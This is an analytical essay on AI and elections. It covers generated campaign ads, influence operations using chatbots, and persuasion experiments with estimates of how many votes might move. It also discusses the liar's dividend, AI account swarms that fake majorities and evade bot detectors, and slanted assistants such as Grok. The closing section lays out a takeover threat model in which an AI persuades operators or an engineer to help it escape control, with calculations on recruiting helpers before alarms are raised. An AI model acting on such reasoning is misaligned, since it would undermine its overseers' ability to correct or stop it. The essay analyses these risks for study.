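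Spending more on ads also doesn't bring proportionally more viewers. According to The Downballot's *Why the GOP's spending advantage is nowhere near as big*, Republicans accounted for 60% of advertising spending across nine competitive Senate races by the end of September but only 54% of the airings, partly because outside groups pay more than candidates for the same airtime.

### What the advertisements showed

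Some AI-generated campaign material was cartoons that nobody could mistake for news. Mike Rogers, a Republican in Michigan, showed his opponent Abdul El-Sayed and three well-known left-wing figures inside a Trojan horse with a banner reading "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM". Other material imitated reality, such as a video from the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee that showed James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, reading out social media posts he had written years earlier. Talarico never filmed the video. The Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune reported that the words "AI-generated" appeared in small type in a corner. Another advertisement, from the campaign of his opponent Ken Paxton, showed Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue about God and gender.

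The Senate committee's video is hard to classify because it mixed real quotations with a fake performance. IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) cites a column in which the AI researcher Oren Etzioni says the video also had Talarico voice comments he never made. A viewer who knows that the quoted posts are genuine may reasonably assume the comments are too.

Labels did little to help. Only 27% of the 220 advertisements counted by October carried an AI disclaimer, and in one of Paxton's videos it appeared for three seconds. Whether an advertisement had a disclaimer also did not depend on how misleading it was. The attack on El-Sayed that showed him with cards reading "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11" had one, but an advertisement that showed Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia having beauty treatments to cover up his "ugly record" did not.

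Generated content appeals to campaigns partly because it costs less. Fred Davis, who makes campaign advertisements, reportedly said that a scene which once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate. IBTimes UK got the figure through two other publications, and it is for a lavish scene, so it is a poor guide to the average cost. It is more relevant to scenes like the Trojan horse, which a Senate campaign would have been unlikely to build.

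### Did the advertisements work?

After the vote, NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reported that many of the Republicans these ads supported had lost. Paxton lost to Talarico, and Bruce Blakeman lost to Governor Kathy Hochul of New York, whom his campaign had shown promoting a "political delusion pill". Strategists from both parties found the ads unmemorable. A programmer in Dallas remembered thinking that one was clearly fake but could not recall anything in it.

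None of this measures an effect. Election results alone can support either conclusion, since Paxton won his primary against Senator John Cornyn after an AI advertisement supporting Paxton showed Cornyn dancing with a Democrat. Candidates who are behind may also spend more and take more risks, which would make AI advertisements appear to hurt the candidates who buy them. Polls in Texas are slightly better evidence. The Downballot reported in the autumn that Talarico's three-point lead had not changed after a surge of Republican advertising, but most of that advertising did not use AI, and the lead might have grown without the surge. Viewers who forget the details of a video may still be influenced by it, since the Amsterdam viewers thought less of a politician after watching a deepfake they found hard to believe.

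A campaign could have measured the effect of using AI in an advertisement by showing the AI version in some randomly chosen areas and an ordinary version in others. No such test appears in the reporting on 2026.

### Covert influence operations

An influence operation is a coordinated effort, often by a state, to shift opinion while hiding who is behind it. Most of the evidence about AI in these operations comes from the companies whose models the operators used. Unlike outside researchers, these companies can see what someone typed into a chatbot, but they usually know less about what happened to the text afterwards. They also report only the operations they catch.

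OpenAI's first detailed report, in May 2024, described five operations linked to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli firm. They used OpenAI's models to write comments and articles in several languages, correct grammar and debug code. OpenAI rated none of the five above step 2 on a six-step scale devised by the investigator Ben Nimmo. Step 1 means the material stays within one community on one platform, and step 6 means it provokes a policy response or a call for violence.

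Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups accounted for three-quarters of the use of its Gemini model by influence operations, and that influence operations gained more in productivity than in new abilities. Microsoft reported in August 2024 that nearly all the state-backed groups it followed had tried AI-generated content, but many had gone back to simpler methods, such as putting a trusted news organisation's logo on a false story.

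In 2025, Anthropic found that a commercial operator with several clients had used its model Claude to manage more than 100 fake social media accounts, each with its own political persona. Claude wrote comments and, in a more novel use, decided when each account should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, though nothing they posted went viral. Because a person used to have to make these decisions for every account, automating them could allow larger operations than automating the writing alone.

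Company reports rarely compare an operation before and after it began using AI, so they usually can't show whether AI made it better. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023, the site began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from other sources, and it then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. People who were shown articles from before and after the change found the newer ones about as persuasive and credible as the old. The study did not measure how many Americans read the articles or changed their minds.

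In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed an Iranian effort to reach the readers of existing news outlets. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write articles in their names, and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, one of the researchers who studied the Russian-linked website, said the copy seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish it. A local newspaper already has readers who trust it, so placing a story there avoids having to build a following from nothing, as a fake account must. Small newsrooms also have few people to check a freelancer's identity, and the time it takes to write a plausible article used to give them some protection. Even a published article may have few readers,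 though, and it is not known how many people read these.

### The case that fears are overblown

Simon, Altay and Mercier set out the sceptics' argument in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), before most of these events. They reply separately to the claims that AI will increase the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation.

On quantity, they argue that false content was never scarce. Anyone who wants a conspiracy theory can already find hundreds. Most people see little misinformation because they get their news from mainstream sources, and a small, highly motivated minority consumes most of it. A tenfold increase in supply would not give anyone more time to read it. On quality, forgers could already make convincing pictures with ordinary editing software, but often didn't because a crude fake served their purpose. On personalisation, tailoring messages with a model still requires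 data about the targets and a way to reach them, and targeted political messages had shown limited effects.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan studied cases from that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, such as those in which a campaign had used AI to translate a speech. For the deceptive half, they judged that someone without AI could have made something similar at modest cost, by hiring an impersonator or taking an old photograph out of context.

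A third strand of evidence suggests that voters are hard to persuade. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) pooled 49 field experiments and put its best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections at zero. Most voters already support a party and have heard the main arguments by autumn. If canvassers can't change their votes in person, fake articles are unlikely to either.

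Much of this has held up. Personalisation helped only slightly in the 2025 persuasion experiments, which supports the third reply, and most of the operations that companies have exposed reached few people, which supports the first. The quiet elections of 2024 are weaker support than they seem, though. Experts told PolitiFact that safeguards and legislation had limited harmful uses of AI that year. If so, 2024 shows what happened when companies took precautions, and those precautions may not last. Ahmed, of the Brennan Center for Justice, reports that leading chatbots were still producing images of false election claims weeks before the 2026 midterms.

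### Voters who ask the machine

The argument about attention does not apply when a voter opens a chatbot to ask a question, because the answer already has a reader. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau et al., 2025) uses a survey of 2,499 people in Britain to estimate that, in the week before the 2024 general election, up to 13% of eligible voters used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice. More people have taken up chatbots since, so the share is probably higher now.

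Others get AI answers without choosing to. Google began putting AI summaries above its search results in the United States in May 2024, and said in July 2025 that two billion people a month were seeing them worldwide. The Pew Research Center found that Americans clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of searches with a summary and 15% of those without one. Many people evidently read the summary and stop, though searches that trigger a summary may need fewer clicks anyway.

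So far the effect on voters' knowledge looks harmless or even good. In Luettgau and colleagues' experiments, people who asked a chatbot about political issues learned as much as people who searched the internet. In tests between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center found that chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, although most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, including their own.

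Chatbots' voting advice is more troubling. Before the Dutch general election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority gave four chatbots the profiles of voters whose views matched particular parties and asked which party each voter should choose. In 56% of cases, the chatbots put either Geert Wilders' Party for Freedom or the left-wing alliance GreenLeft–Labour first, whatever the profile. Nobody has suggested that the companies intended this. A voter could not have noticed the pattern, because she would have seen only her own answer.

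Foreign operators may also try to influence the sources chatbots use. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites in a third of its tests. Researchers later tested four chatbots with different questions and found such claims in only 5% of answers, mostly on obscure subjects with few other sources. The lower figure is probably closer to what an ordinary user would see. But the Iranian stories would be more dangerous through chatbots than their readership suggests, because a chatbot searching for a neglected subject might treat a real local newspaper as a good source.

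Given all this, the sceptics' point about decided voters is more convincing than their point about attention. But people who ask a chatbot how to vote are more likely than average to be undecided, and in experiments chatbots had their largest effects where opinions were least settled.

### How many votes could a chatbot move?

A rough estimate multiplies four quantities:

votes gained = people reached × share who converse × effect × share persisting

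The effect is the increase in the probability that a person votes for the candidate. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, chatbots raised intended votes by 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points in the United States and by up to 7.2 points in Canada. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of the effect on policy opinions lasted a month. Nobody has measured how long a change in an intended vote lasts, so the 40% figure has to be used as a substitute.

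The table covers two hypothetical cases in a state where 4 million people vote. In the first, a campaign advertises its own chatbot to half of the voters, and 0.5% of those who see the advertisement have a proper conversation with it. That response rate is invented, but most people ignore most advertisements. In the second, 13% of voters consult a popular assistant that leans towards one candidate and argues as hard as the chatbots in the experiments. Each case has a moderate estimate and one that assumes the effect is as large as the Canadian one and does not fade before election day.

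| Scenario | People reached | Share who converse | Effect | Share persisting | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign chatbot, moderate | 2,000,000 | 0.5% | 0.02 | 0.4 | 80 |
| Campaign chatbot, high | 2,000,000 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 1 | 700 |
| Slanted assistant, moderate | 4,000,000 | 13% | 0.02 | 0.4 | 4,160 |
| Slanted assistant, high | 4,000,000 | 13% | 0.07 | 1 | 36,400 |

The number of votes a chatbot changes depends mostly on the share of people who talk to it, which could be anything from a tiny fraction of one per cent to more than a tenth. Moving from a campaign's chatbot to an assistant that people already use multiplies the number of votes changed by 52, and a factor of 26 comes from the larger share of people who talk to it. Making the chatbot far more persuasive and its effect permanent multiplies the number by about nine. Most research has studied how much a chatbot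 persuades the people who talk to it, which varies about fivefold between the American and Canadian figures.

The moderate estimate for the slanted assistant is 0.1% of the vote, and the high estimate is 0.9%. If every vote gained came from the opponent, the margin would change by twice as much. That would decide only a very close race, such as Florida in 2000, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes, and with it the presidency. Both estimates are probably too high for any assistant now in use, because assistants don't normally campaign for a candidate, and journalists and rival parties would soon notice one that did. The formula also leaves out opposing messages from other sources.

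The same arithmetic explains why nobody has found an effect. Suppose that researchers wanted to detect a rise from 50.0% to 50.1% in a candidate's support by comparing two randomly assigned groups. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group would need:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.001² ≈ 3.9 million people

That is nearly twice the number of voters in the imaginary state. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, which is too large to detect such a small shift. The evidence we have now would look the same whether generated content had moved 4,000 votes there in 2026 or none. The lack of a proven effect does count against claims that AI has swung whole electorates by five or ten points, since polls would probably have detected shifts that large.

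## How could generated content damage public debate without changing many votes?

Generated content could make the debate before an election worse without changing the winner, or even moving the result by a tenth of a per cent. It could do this by weakening three things that useful debate depends on. In the town with the flood-defence tax, residents need to accept some of the same facts, such as how far the river rose last winter. They also need a fair idea of what their neighbours think, to decide whether to press on, compromise or give up. And when somebody tries to influence them, they need to be able to find out who it is and reply.

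### When genuine evidence can pass for fake

Suppose someone leaks a genuine recording in which a mayor promises a construction contract to a friend. The mayor can now claim that AI produced it. In 2019, the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of such a claim the liar's dividend. The claim can work even if no deepfake of the mayor exists, as long as voters know someone could have made one.

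*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) turns the idea into a calculation. In a simplified form, the dividend is the probability that a sensible viewer, unable to examine the recording, would assign to its being fake:

dividend = 1 − genuine ÷ (genuine + fake)

The dividend is about 5% if people believe that 5 fakes circulate for every 100 genuine recordings of this kind, and 50% if they believe the numbers are equal. Because the dividend depends on what people believe, alarm about deepfakes can raise it even where few people see one. In Canada's 2025 election, for instance, deepfake posts typically drew fewer views than other posts, according to *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025).

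Digital signatures would make some genuine recordings easier to believe and others harder. Suppose that there are 100 genuine recordings and 5 fakes, and that 90 of the genuine ones carry a signature no forger could copy. The mayor could no longer deny a signed recording, but the unsigned ones would consist of 10 genuine recordings and 5 fakes, so the chance that an unsigned recording was fake would rise from 5% to 33%. A resident who had filmed him on an old phone that couldn't sign recordings would be harder to believe than before.

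Voters may not reason like this. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested how people respond in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some read a transcript and others watched the video. In most of the experiments, the politician then either said nothing or falsely called the story fake. In one version of the false claim, the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in the other, the politician blamed political opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

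The table shows how far, in standard deviations, each claim raised support compared with silence in the two experiments that used both text and video.

| Evidence of the scandal | Claim stressing uncertainty | Claim blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Text, February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Text, November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Video, November 2022 | No significant effect | 0.14 |

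In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response from the politician said they would not support him or her. That share fell to 32% to 34% among people who saw either false claim. The false claims even won some support from voters of the opposing party, but they mostly failed when the scandal was on video. Part of that difference may come from the wording, because calling a video a deepfake implies that somebody made the effort to fake it, while disputing a written story only requires saying it is wrong.

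AI's role in this is less clear. In another of the experiments, calling a written story misinformation worked better than apologising, by 0.10 standard deviations, but not significantly better than simply denying the story, as politicians have always done. Schiff and colleagues point out that simple denials may work better now that people doubt so much of what they read, but their design could not test this. The false claims of misinformation also did not reduce trust in the media compared with staying silent.

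Video may now give less protection against false claims of fakery than it did in 2021. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports an experiment from early 2024 in which 182 people in Germany watched genuine clips of two American state politicians slurring their words, along with the claim that the politicians were drunk. Participants who then read that the clip was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 7, than those who read an apology. They were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated.

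But a politician who apologizes admits to being drunk at work and confirms that the video is real, so this comparison makes the false deepfake claim look more effective than it is. The researchers' analysis supports that reading, since only 0.2 of the 1.2 points came through greater suspicion of the video. A version of the study in which the politician stays silent would better show whether a false deepfake claim now works against footage.

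Public figures are trying to dismiss apparently real footage as AI-generated. In September 2025, reporters asked Donald Trump about a video of someone throwing something from an upper window of the White House. He said it was probably AI, although his press team had indicated that it was real, according to Sentinel Colorado's *Artificial intelligence, apparently, is the new "fake news"*. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, found the shadows in the video physically consistent, Newsday (2025) reported.

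Such claims don't always succeed. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes how the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed an authentic recording as a deepfake. Relatively few people believed him, and many who responded cited his reputation. The calculation above doesn't account for what a denial reveals about the person making it, or for how little a known liar's denial is worth as evidence.

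Doubt about real footage can also spread when nobody is lying. On 12 March 2026, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, appeared in a video about the conflict with Iran, and a blurry still seemed to show six fingers on one hand. Some users concluded that the video was fake and that he was dead. Fact-checkers explained that the extra finger was the edge of his palm. Grok, the chatbot built into X, still told users that the footage was AI-generated, and further videos meant to prove that he was alive met with more suspicion (Chowdhury, 2026, *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*).

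A false denial may be useful even if it convinces nobody. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) makes this point about war crimes trials, where a commander can claim that a recorded order is a clone of his voice. The prosecution then has to spend time and money authenticating the file. If a mayor says the same about a recording of him, a local newspaper with two reporters may drop the story because it can't spare anyone to check.

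### A majority that isn't there

People often judge an opinion partly by how many others hold it, which can be reasonable. If 41 neighbours each have a 60% chance of being right about whether the flood defences will work, and they make up their minds independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. But if they all repeat what one of them said, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, no more often than a single neighbour would be.

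In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could counterfeit this kind of agreement. They define a swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep their own identities and memories, pursue a shared aim in varied words, adapt to the reactions they get, and need little human supervision. In the town, such accounts might join a parents' group, an anglers' forum and a page for local shopkeepers, and spend months chatting about school dinners and bait. Each would then express doubts about the flood tax in terms that suit its group, and "like" posts by the other accounts. The resident would see the same opinion in seemingly unrelated places, conclude that the town had turned against the tax, and perhaps repeat the opinion herself, adding a real person to the false majority.

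Older software for catching such operations looks for accounts that behave suspiciously alike, such as by posting the same text within minutes of each other. Accounts that write differently and post at irregular times are harder for it to detect. *TeleTwin* (2026) cites research in which detectors trained on older data lost accuracy against a simulated botnet run by language models, and says that other researchers have documented such botnets outside simulations. In another simulation, AI agents coordinated a propaganda campaign without human direction, according to USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026).

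None of this shows that a swarm has changed what real people believe about their neighbours. Schroeder and colleagues wrote a policy article, not an experimental report, and they describe most of the harms as conditional. Their own historical example also gives reason for doubt. During Russia's operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this to human operators being expensive and slow. But if the obstacle was getting people's attention, as sceptics about misinformation argue, cheaper accounts would mostly reach the same small minority. The swarm in the town avoids this problem only because it joins groups that already have an audience, and it would have to go unnoticed there for months.

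The best field case involves officials instead of voters. In June 2025, the board of the agency that regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in Southern California considered a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. It received more than 20,000 comments against the plan. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by GovTech, found that the comments had come through CiviClick, an advocacy platform that uses AI. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports that a public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired the firm. CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026) reports that when the agency's staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written the message or did not know about it. The board rejected the plan 7 to 5.

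Two members changing their votes would have reversed that decision, so the comments could have mattered, but it is not known whether they did. Nor is it known how many of the 20,000 came from residents who had agreed to send them, and three denials are too few to tell. Lobbyists have organised mass letters for decades, but a text generator can word each letter differently, so that officials can't recognise them as one form letter with many signatures. The same tools could help people who struggle to write to their representatives, which makes the tools harder to ban outright.

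People might respond by ignoring online crowds, which would protect them from false majorities but also make real ones count for less. If 2,000 real residents wrote to the council about the flood tax, a councillor who disliked their view could call them bots. Schroeder and colleagues expect such accusations, and suggest that some operators may want to be caught, because an exposed swarm makes people suspicious of everyone else.

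### Control over the assistant

The maker of a popular assistant already has an audience, while a swarm has to attract one. People ask the assistant questions in private and may treat its answers as the result of their own research. If the company changes how the assistant answers, millions of conversations can change on the same day.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher and colleagues had 299 American Democrats and Republicans consult a chatbot with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant. Participants used it while forming opinions on little-known political topics or dividing a city's budget as if they were mayor. They moved towards the chatbot's slant even when it ran against their own party. The unfamiliar topics probably made this easier, since effects were also larger on the Massachusetts drug measure than on Trump and Harris.

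A writing assistant can influence someone without presenting any argument. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, with suggestions that favored one side. The suggestions influenced what these people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. They may have accepted a suggestion to save typing, then come to regard it as their own view.

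The slant can also spread to people who never use the assistant. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) compares posts before and after language models edited them, then simulates how the edited posts would affect opinion on real social networks. In the simulations, the more the editing favoured one side, the further average opinion moved that way.

A simpler model than the one in that paper shows how a small slant can grow. Suppose that each person's opinion is a mixture of their original view, with weight s, and the average of what they read, with weight 1 − s. A share φ of posts passes through an assistant that shifts each one by b points. Once opinions settle, the average has moved by:

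shift = φ × b × (1 − s) ÷ s

Suppose s, which measures how firmly people hold their original views, is 0.25, and the assistant edits half of all posts, adding 2 points to each. The average opinion then moves by 3 points, more than the assistant adds to any single post, because people respond to slanted posts and then write new ones that start from their shifted position. If s is 0.5, the average moves by only 1 point. Real people also read things outside the network, which would reduce the shift further.

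Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, provides some evidence both for and against the idea that users and journalists would notice a slanted assistant. On 14 May 2025, it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the instructions an operator places before every conversation. In July, Grok praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update, active for about 16 hours, that included instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people.

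Users caught both changes quickly because the results were absurd or grotesque. But an instruction to mention the costs of a policy before its benefits would produce answers that each look normal. The Dutch data protection authority had to test chatbots systematically to discover that they kept recommending the same two parties. Shapira asks in *Using AI?* what protects a model from a single rogue employee. If xAI's account of the May incident is right, one person was able to alter what a widely used chatbot told the public, and the company's procedures evidently did not prevent it.

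Outsiders can try to influence a chatbot by changing the text it draws on. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Russian Pravda network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and attract few visitors. They infer that the network is aimed at programs that collect text for language models. They also warn that false stories could become fixed in a model when its developer next trains it. However, a chatbot that repeats such a story may only have found it in a live search, and the developer can then block the site without retraining the model.

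### Do rival persuaders cancel out?

Although whoever controls the most persuasive AI systems could gain an advantage in every public argument, rivals will have such systems too, and their opposing arguments may leave public opinion roughly where it started. Older experiments in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (Chong and Druckman, 2007) lend this some support, since strong arguments on opposite sides tended to offset each other. A strong argument also beat a weak one even when people encountered the weak one more often, so the offsetting depends on both sides having arguments of similar quality.

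It also depends on reach. If each side persuades equally well, the net effect on average opinion is roughly:

net shift = (share reached by A − share reached by B) × effect

Suppose that supporters of the flood tax reach 60% of the town and opponents reach 40%. If both sides use canvassers with the 6.9-point effect found in the 2026 experiments, the supporters gain 1.4 points overall. If both switch to chatbots with a 12.9-point effect, the supporters gain 2.6. Both sides still have the same technology, but the supporters' greater reach now gives them almost twice the advantage. All these effects would be smaller outside a paid experiment, though the ratio between them might not change.

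Even when opposing assistants have equal reach, individuals may not hear both sides. A resident who consults one assistant every day may never ask the other the same question. If half the town uses an assistant that favours the tax and half uses one that opposes it, average opinion stays the same while the two halves disagree more.

Schroeder and colleagues give two reasons why well-meaning AI swarms would not neutralise malicious ones: platforms reward outrage, and honest operators can't use impersonation or deceit. The first reason is doubtful, since Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones. The second is stronger, at least for false majorities. If a malicious campaign invents a thousand local residents, an honest one can't respond by inventing more, and doing so would leave real residents knowing even less about what their neighbours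 think.

Skill at persuasion may be hard to monopolise, since using a reward model made a small open model as persuasive as an older GPT-4o. An established audience is much harder to copy than a model, so the risk of concentrated influence comes more from companies that own a default assistant, a search engine or a social network than from whichever company currently has the best chatbot.

### Correcting beliefs and finding agreement

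AI's ability to change minds can also improve debate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker who examined 128 of the model's claims judged 99.2% of them true and none false.

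The model could respond to the particular photograph or document that had convinced someone. A leaflet can't easily do this, because believers in the same theory often rely on different evidence. Later work by members of the team found that the effect depended on the model being able to present counterevidence, and was similar when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. A fall of 20% still left many people believing, and the most committed believers might refuse such a conversation.

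Chatbots can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. It raised belief about as well as it lowered it. But it became much worse at promoting conspiracies when told to use only accurate information, and a corrective conversation could reverse the increase in belief. This gives the truth some advantage when chatbots argue opposing sides, provided that someone holds both to the facts. The advantage is probably smaller on ordinary policy questions, because there is usually accurate evidence for both sides.

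The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, tries to help people agree rather than persuade them that a theory is false. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes how it works. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a question. A language model drafts several possible group statements, and a reward model predicts how each member would rank them. The software combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and presents the winning statement. Members then criticise it, and the system produces a revised version.

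In experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterward. The revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms. Tessler and colleagues got similar results from a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample. However, the human mediators were other participants with a financial incentive to do well, so the result doesn't establish that the machine can outperform a trained professional. Agreeing on a text is also easier than agreeing on who should pay for a project such as a flood wall.

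In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) placed people and AI participants in networks of 25 and had them choose and revise statements on a divisive topic over eight rounds. Networks that were half human and half AI ended up less polarised than networks of people alone. The researchers call this result preliminary. People may have understood each other better, or they may have drifted towards the AI participants' usual positions. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions and found that neutral models had more influence in groups whose members were alike. That influence could be healthy if the model supplies an objection nobody else in the group would raise.

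Like the Habermas Machine, the persuasive chatbots of the 2025 experiments used a reward model to choose among drafts. Their model predicted which reply would move someone towards a position chosen in advance, whereas the Habermas Machine's predicts which statement a group's members will endorse. An operator mediating the flood tax dispute could start campaigning in it by changing what the reward model predicts, and the residents would see text that was just as fluent and considerate.

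## Could an AI system without a body gain power by persuading people?

A company or government that controls a persuasive assistant already has staff, money and legal authority. A rogue AI would start with none of these. Bengio argued in May 2023 that it could still do great harm by manipulating people, who can act for it in the physical world. The argument needs five premises:

1. The system has a goal that people would oppose if they knew about it.
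2. It can reach people.
3. It can persuade, pay, deceive or threaten some of them.
4. Those people can do things that it cannot.
5. Nobody stops it in time.

The goal does not have to arise inside the system. In the FAQ he wrote a month later, Bengio considers both a person who instructs a very capable AI to do something catastrophic and a person whose careless instructions leave it with a dangerous goal of its own. He also argues that almost any goal could lead a system to protect itself and seek power, because both would help it succeed. He combines the possibilities in a formula and invites readers to supply their own numbers:

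risk = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)]

A means that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a medium-sized company can afford. B means that someone instructs it to do something catastrophic, C that someone makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, and D that existing defences hold. With invented probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 for A to D, the risk of catastrophe is 4.4%. The formula covers every kind of catastrophe, but persuasion matters most for D, because people run the defences. If a system could win over enough of these people to cut D from 0.8 to 0.4, the risk would triple to 13.2%.

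### How the argument developed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed social manipulation as one of six "superpowers" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, alongside abilities such as hacking and strategic planning. He counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, an AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, gain support and encourage people to act in line with its goals. One participant in the group added that the AI might get AI researchers to help it.

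Later writers thought that much weaker persuasion could matter. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020), a speculative post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, described tools that need no goals of their own, such as a chatbot retrained to promote an ideology, or a "coach" that reads a conversation and suggests what to say next. Movements with better tools would keep more of their members and recruit more outsiders. Kokotajlo expected gradual progress, better defences and only a moderate decline in how well society reasons. But he thought even a moderate decline could make people slower to notice and solve problems with AI, so they might lose the chance to prevent a takeover long before one happened.

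The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes tried to define powerful persuasion in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). In her most demanding case, a person talks to an AI after being warned that it may lie and show them fake evidence. The AI counts as highly persuasive if there is an even chance that the person will trust it above other sources for the next few days. Barnes gave a 15% probability that this would become possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She gave a 30% probability to a companion with as much influence on someone's opinions as a charismatic, opinionated partner, and the same probability to an assistant that people trust more than their friends on questions they cannot check.

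Barnes called these numbers "very made-up" and thought persuasion was perhaps a tenth as dangerous as more standard failures to control AI. The experiments with debaters and canvassers measured agreement with a policy, so they did not test her definitions, which concern whom people trust. A chatbot could shift someone's view of a tax by 13 points without becoming the first source they turn to.

### Why a few helpers could be enough

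An AI system would have to persuade thousands of residents to get a flood-defence tax passed, but it might need to persuade only the engineer on duty to get a flood barrier opened on the wrong night. The system's average persuasive effect matters for the vote, but it is little help in predicting whether that engineer would be persuaded.

History offers some support for the idea that a small group can be enough to seize power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. That work concerns people who use AI to seize power, so it is evidence about how much a few helpers can do, but not about whether an AI could recruit them.

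*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests the leaders of AI companies as obvious targets for persuasion. They tend to expect AI to turn out well and, like anyone, are biased towards things they helped create. This is speculation about a handful of people. Bengio makes the more modest point that even a system with no internet connection has to communicate with whoever operates it, and those people can be influenced.

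A system could also compensate for a low success rate by approaching many people. If each approach succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then over n approaches:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a success rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance is 63% after 1,000 approaches and over 99% after 5,000.

But failed attempts have consequences too. Suppose that one person in 20 raises the alarm. If the system approaches people one at a time, the chance that it finds a helper before the first alarm is:

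p ÷ (p + q) = 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.05) ≈ 2%

Here q is the probability of an alarm. If the system contacted all 1,000 people at once, it could expect one helper and 50 alarms. Its success would then depend on whether the helper finished before someone connected the alarms and shut the system down. Neither formula includes the effect of a public warning, which would make everyone else harder to recruit.

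People who are easy to persuade may also lack the access an AI needs. If 200 people have access to a particular computer system and 1 in 1,000 people is susceptible, the chance that any of the 200 is susceptible is only about 18%. Employers often choose people for such positions partly for their caution, which would lower the chance further. Mass recruitment is therefore more dangerous when many different people could do the job than when the AI needs one particular engineer.

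### The agent with false identities

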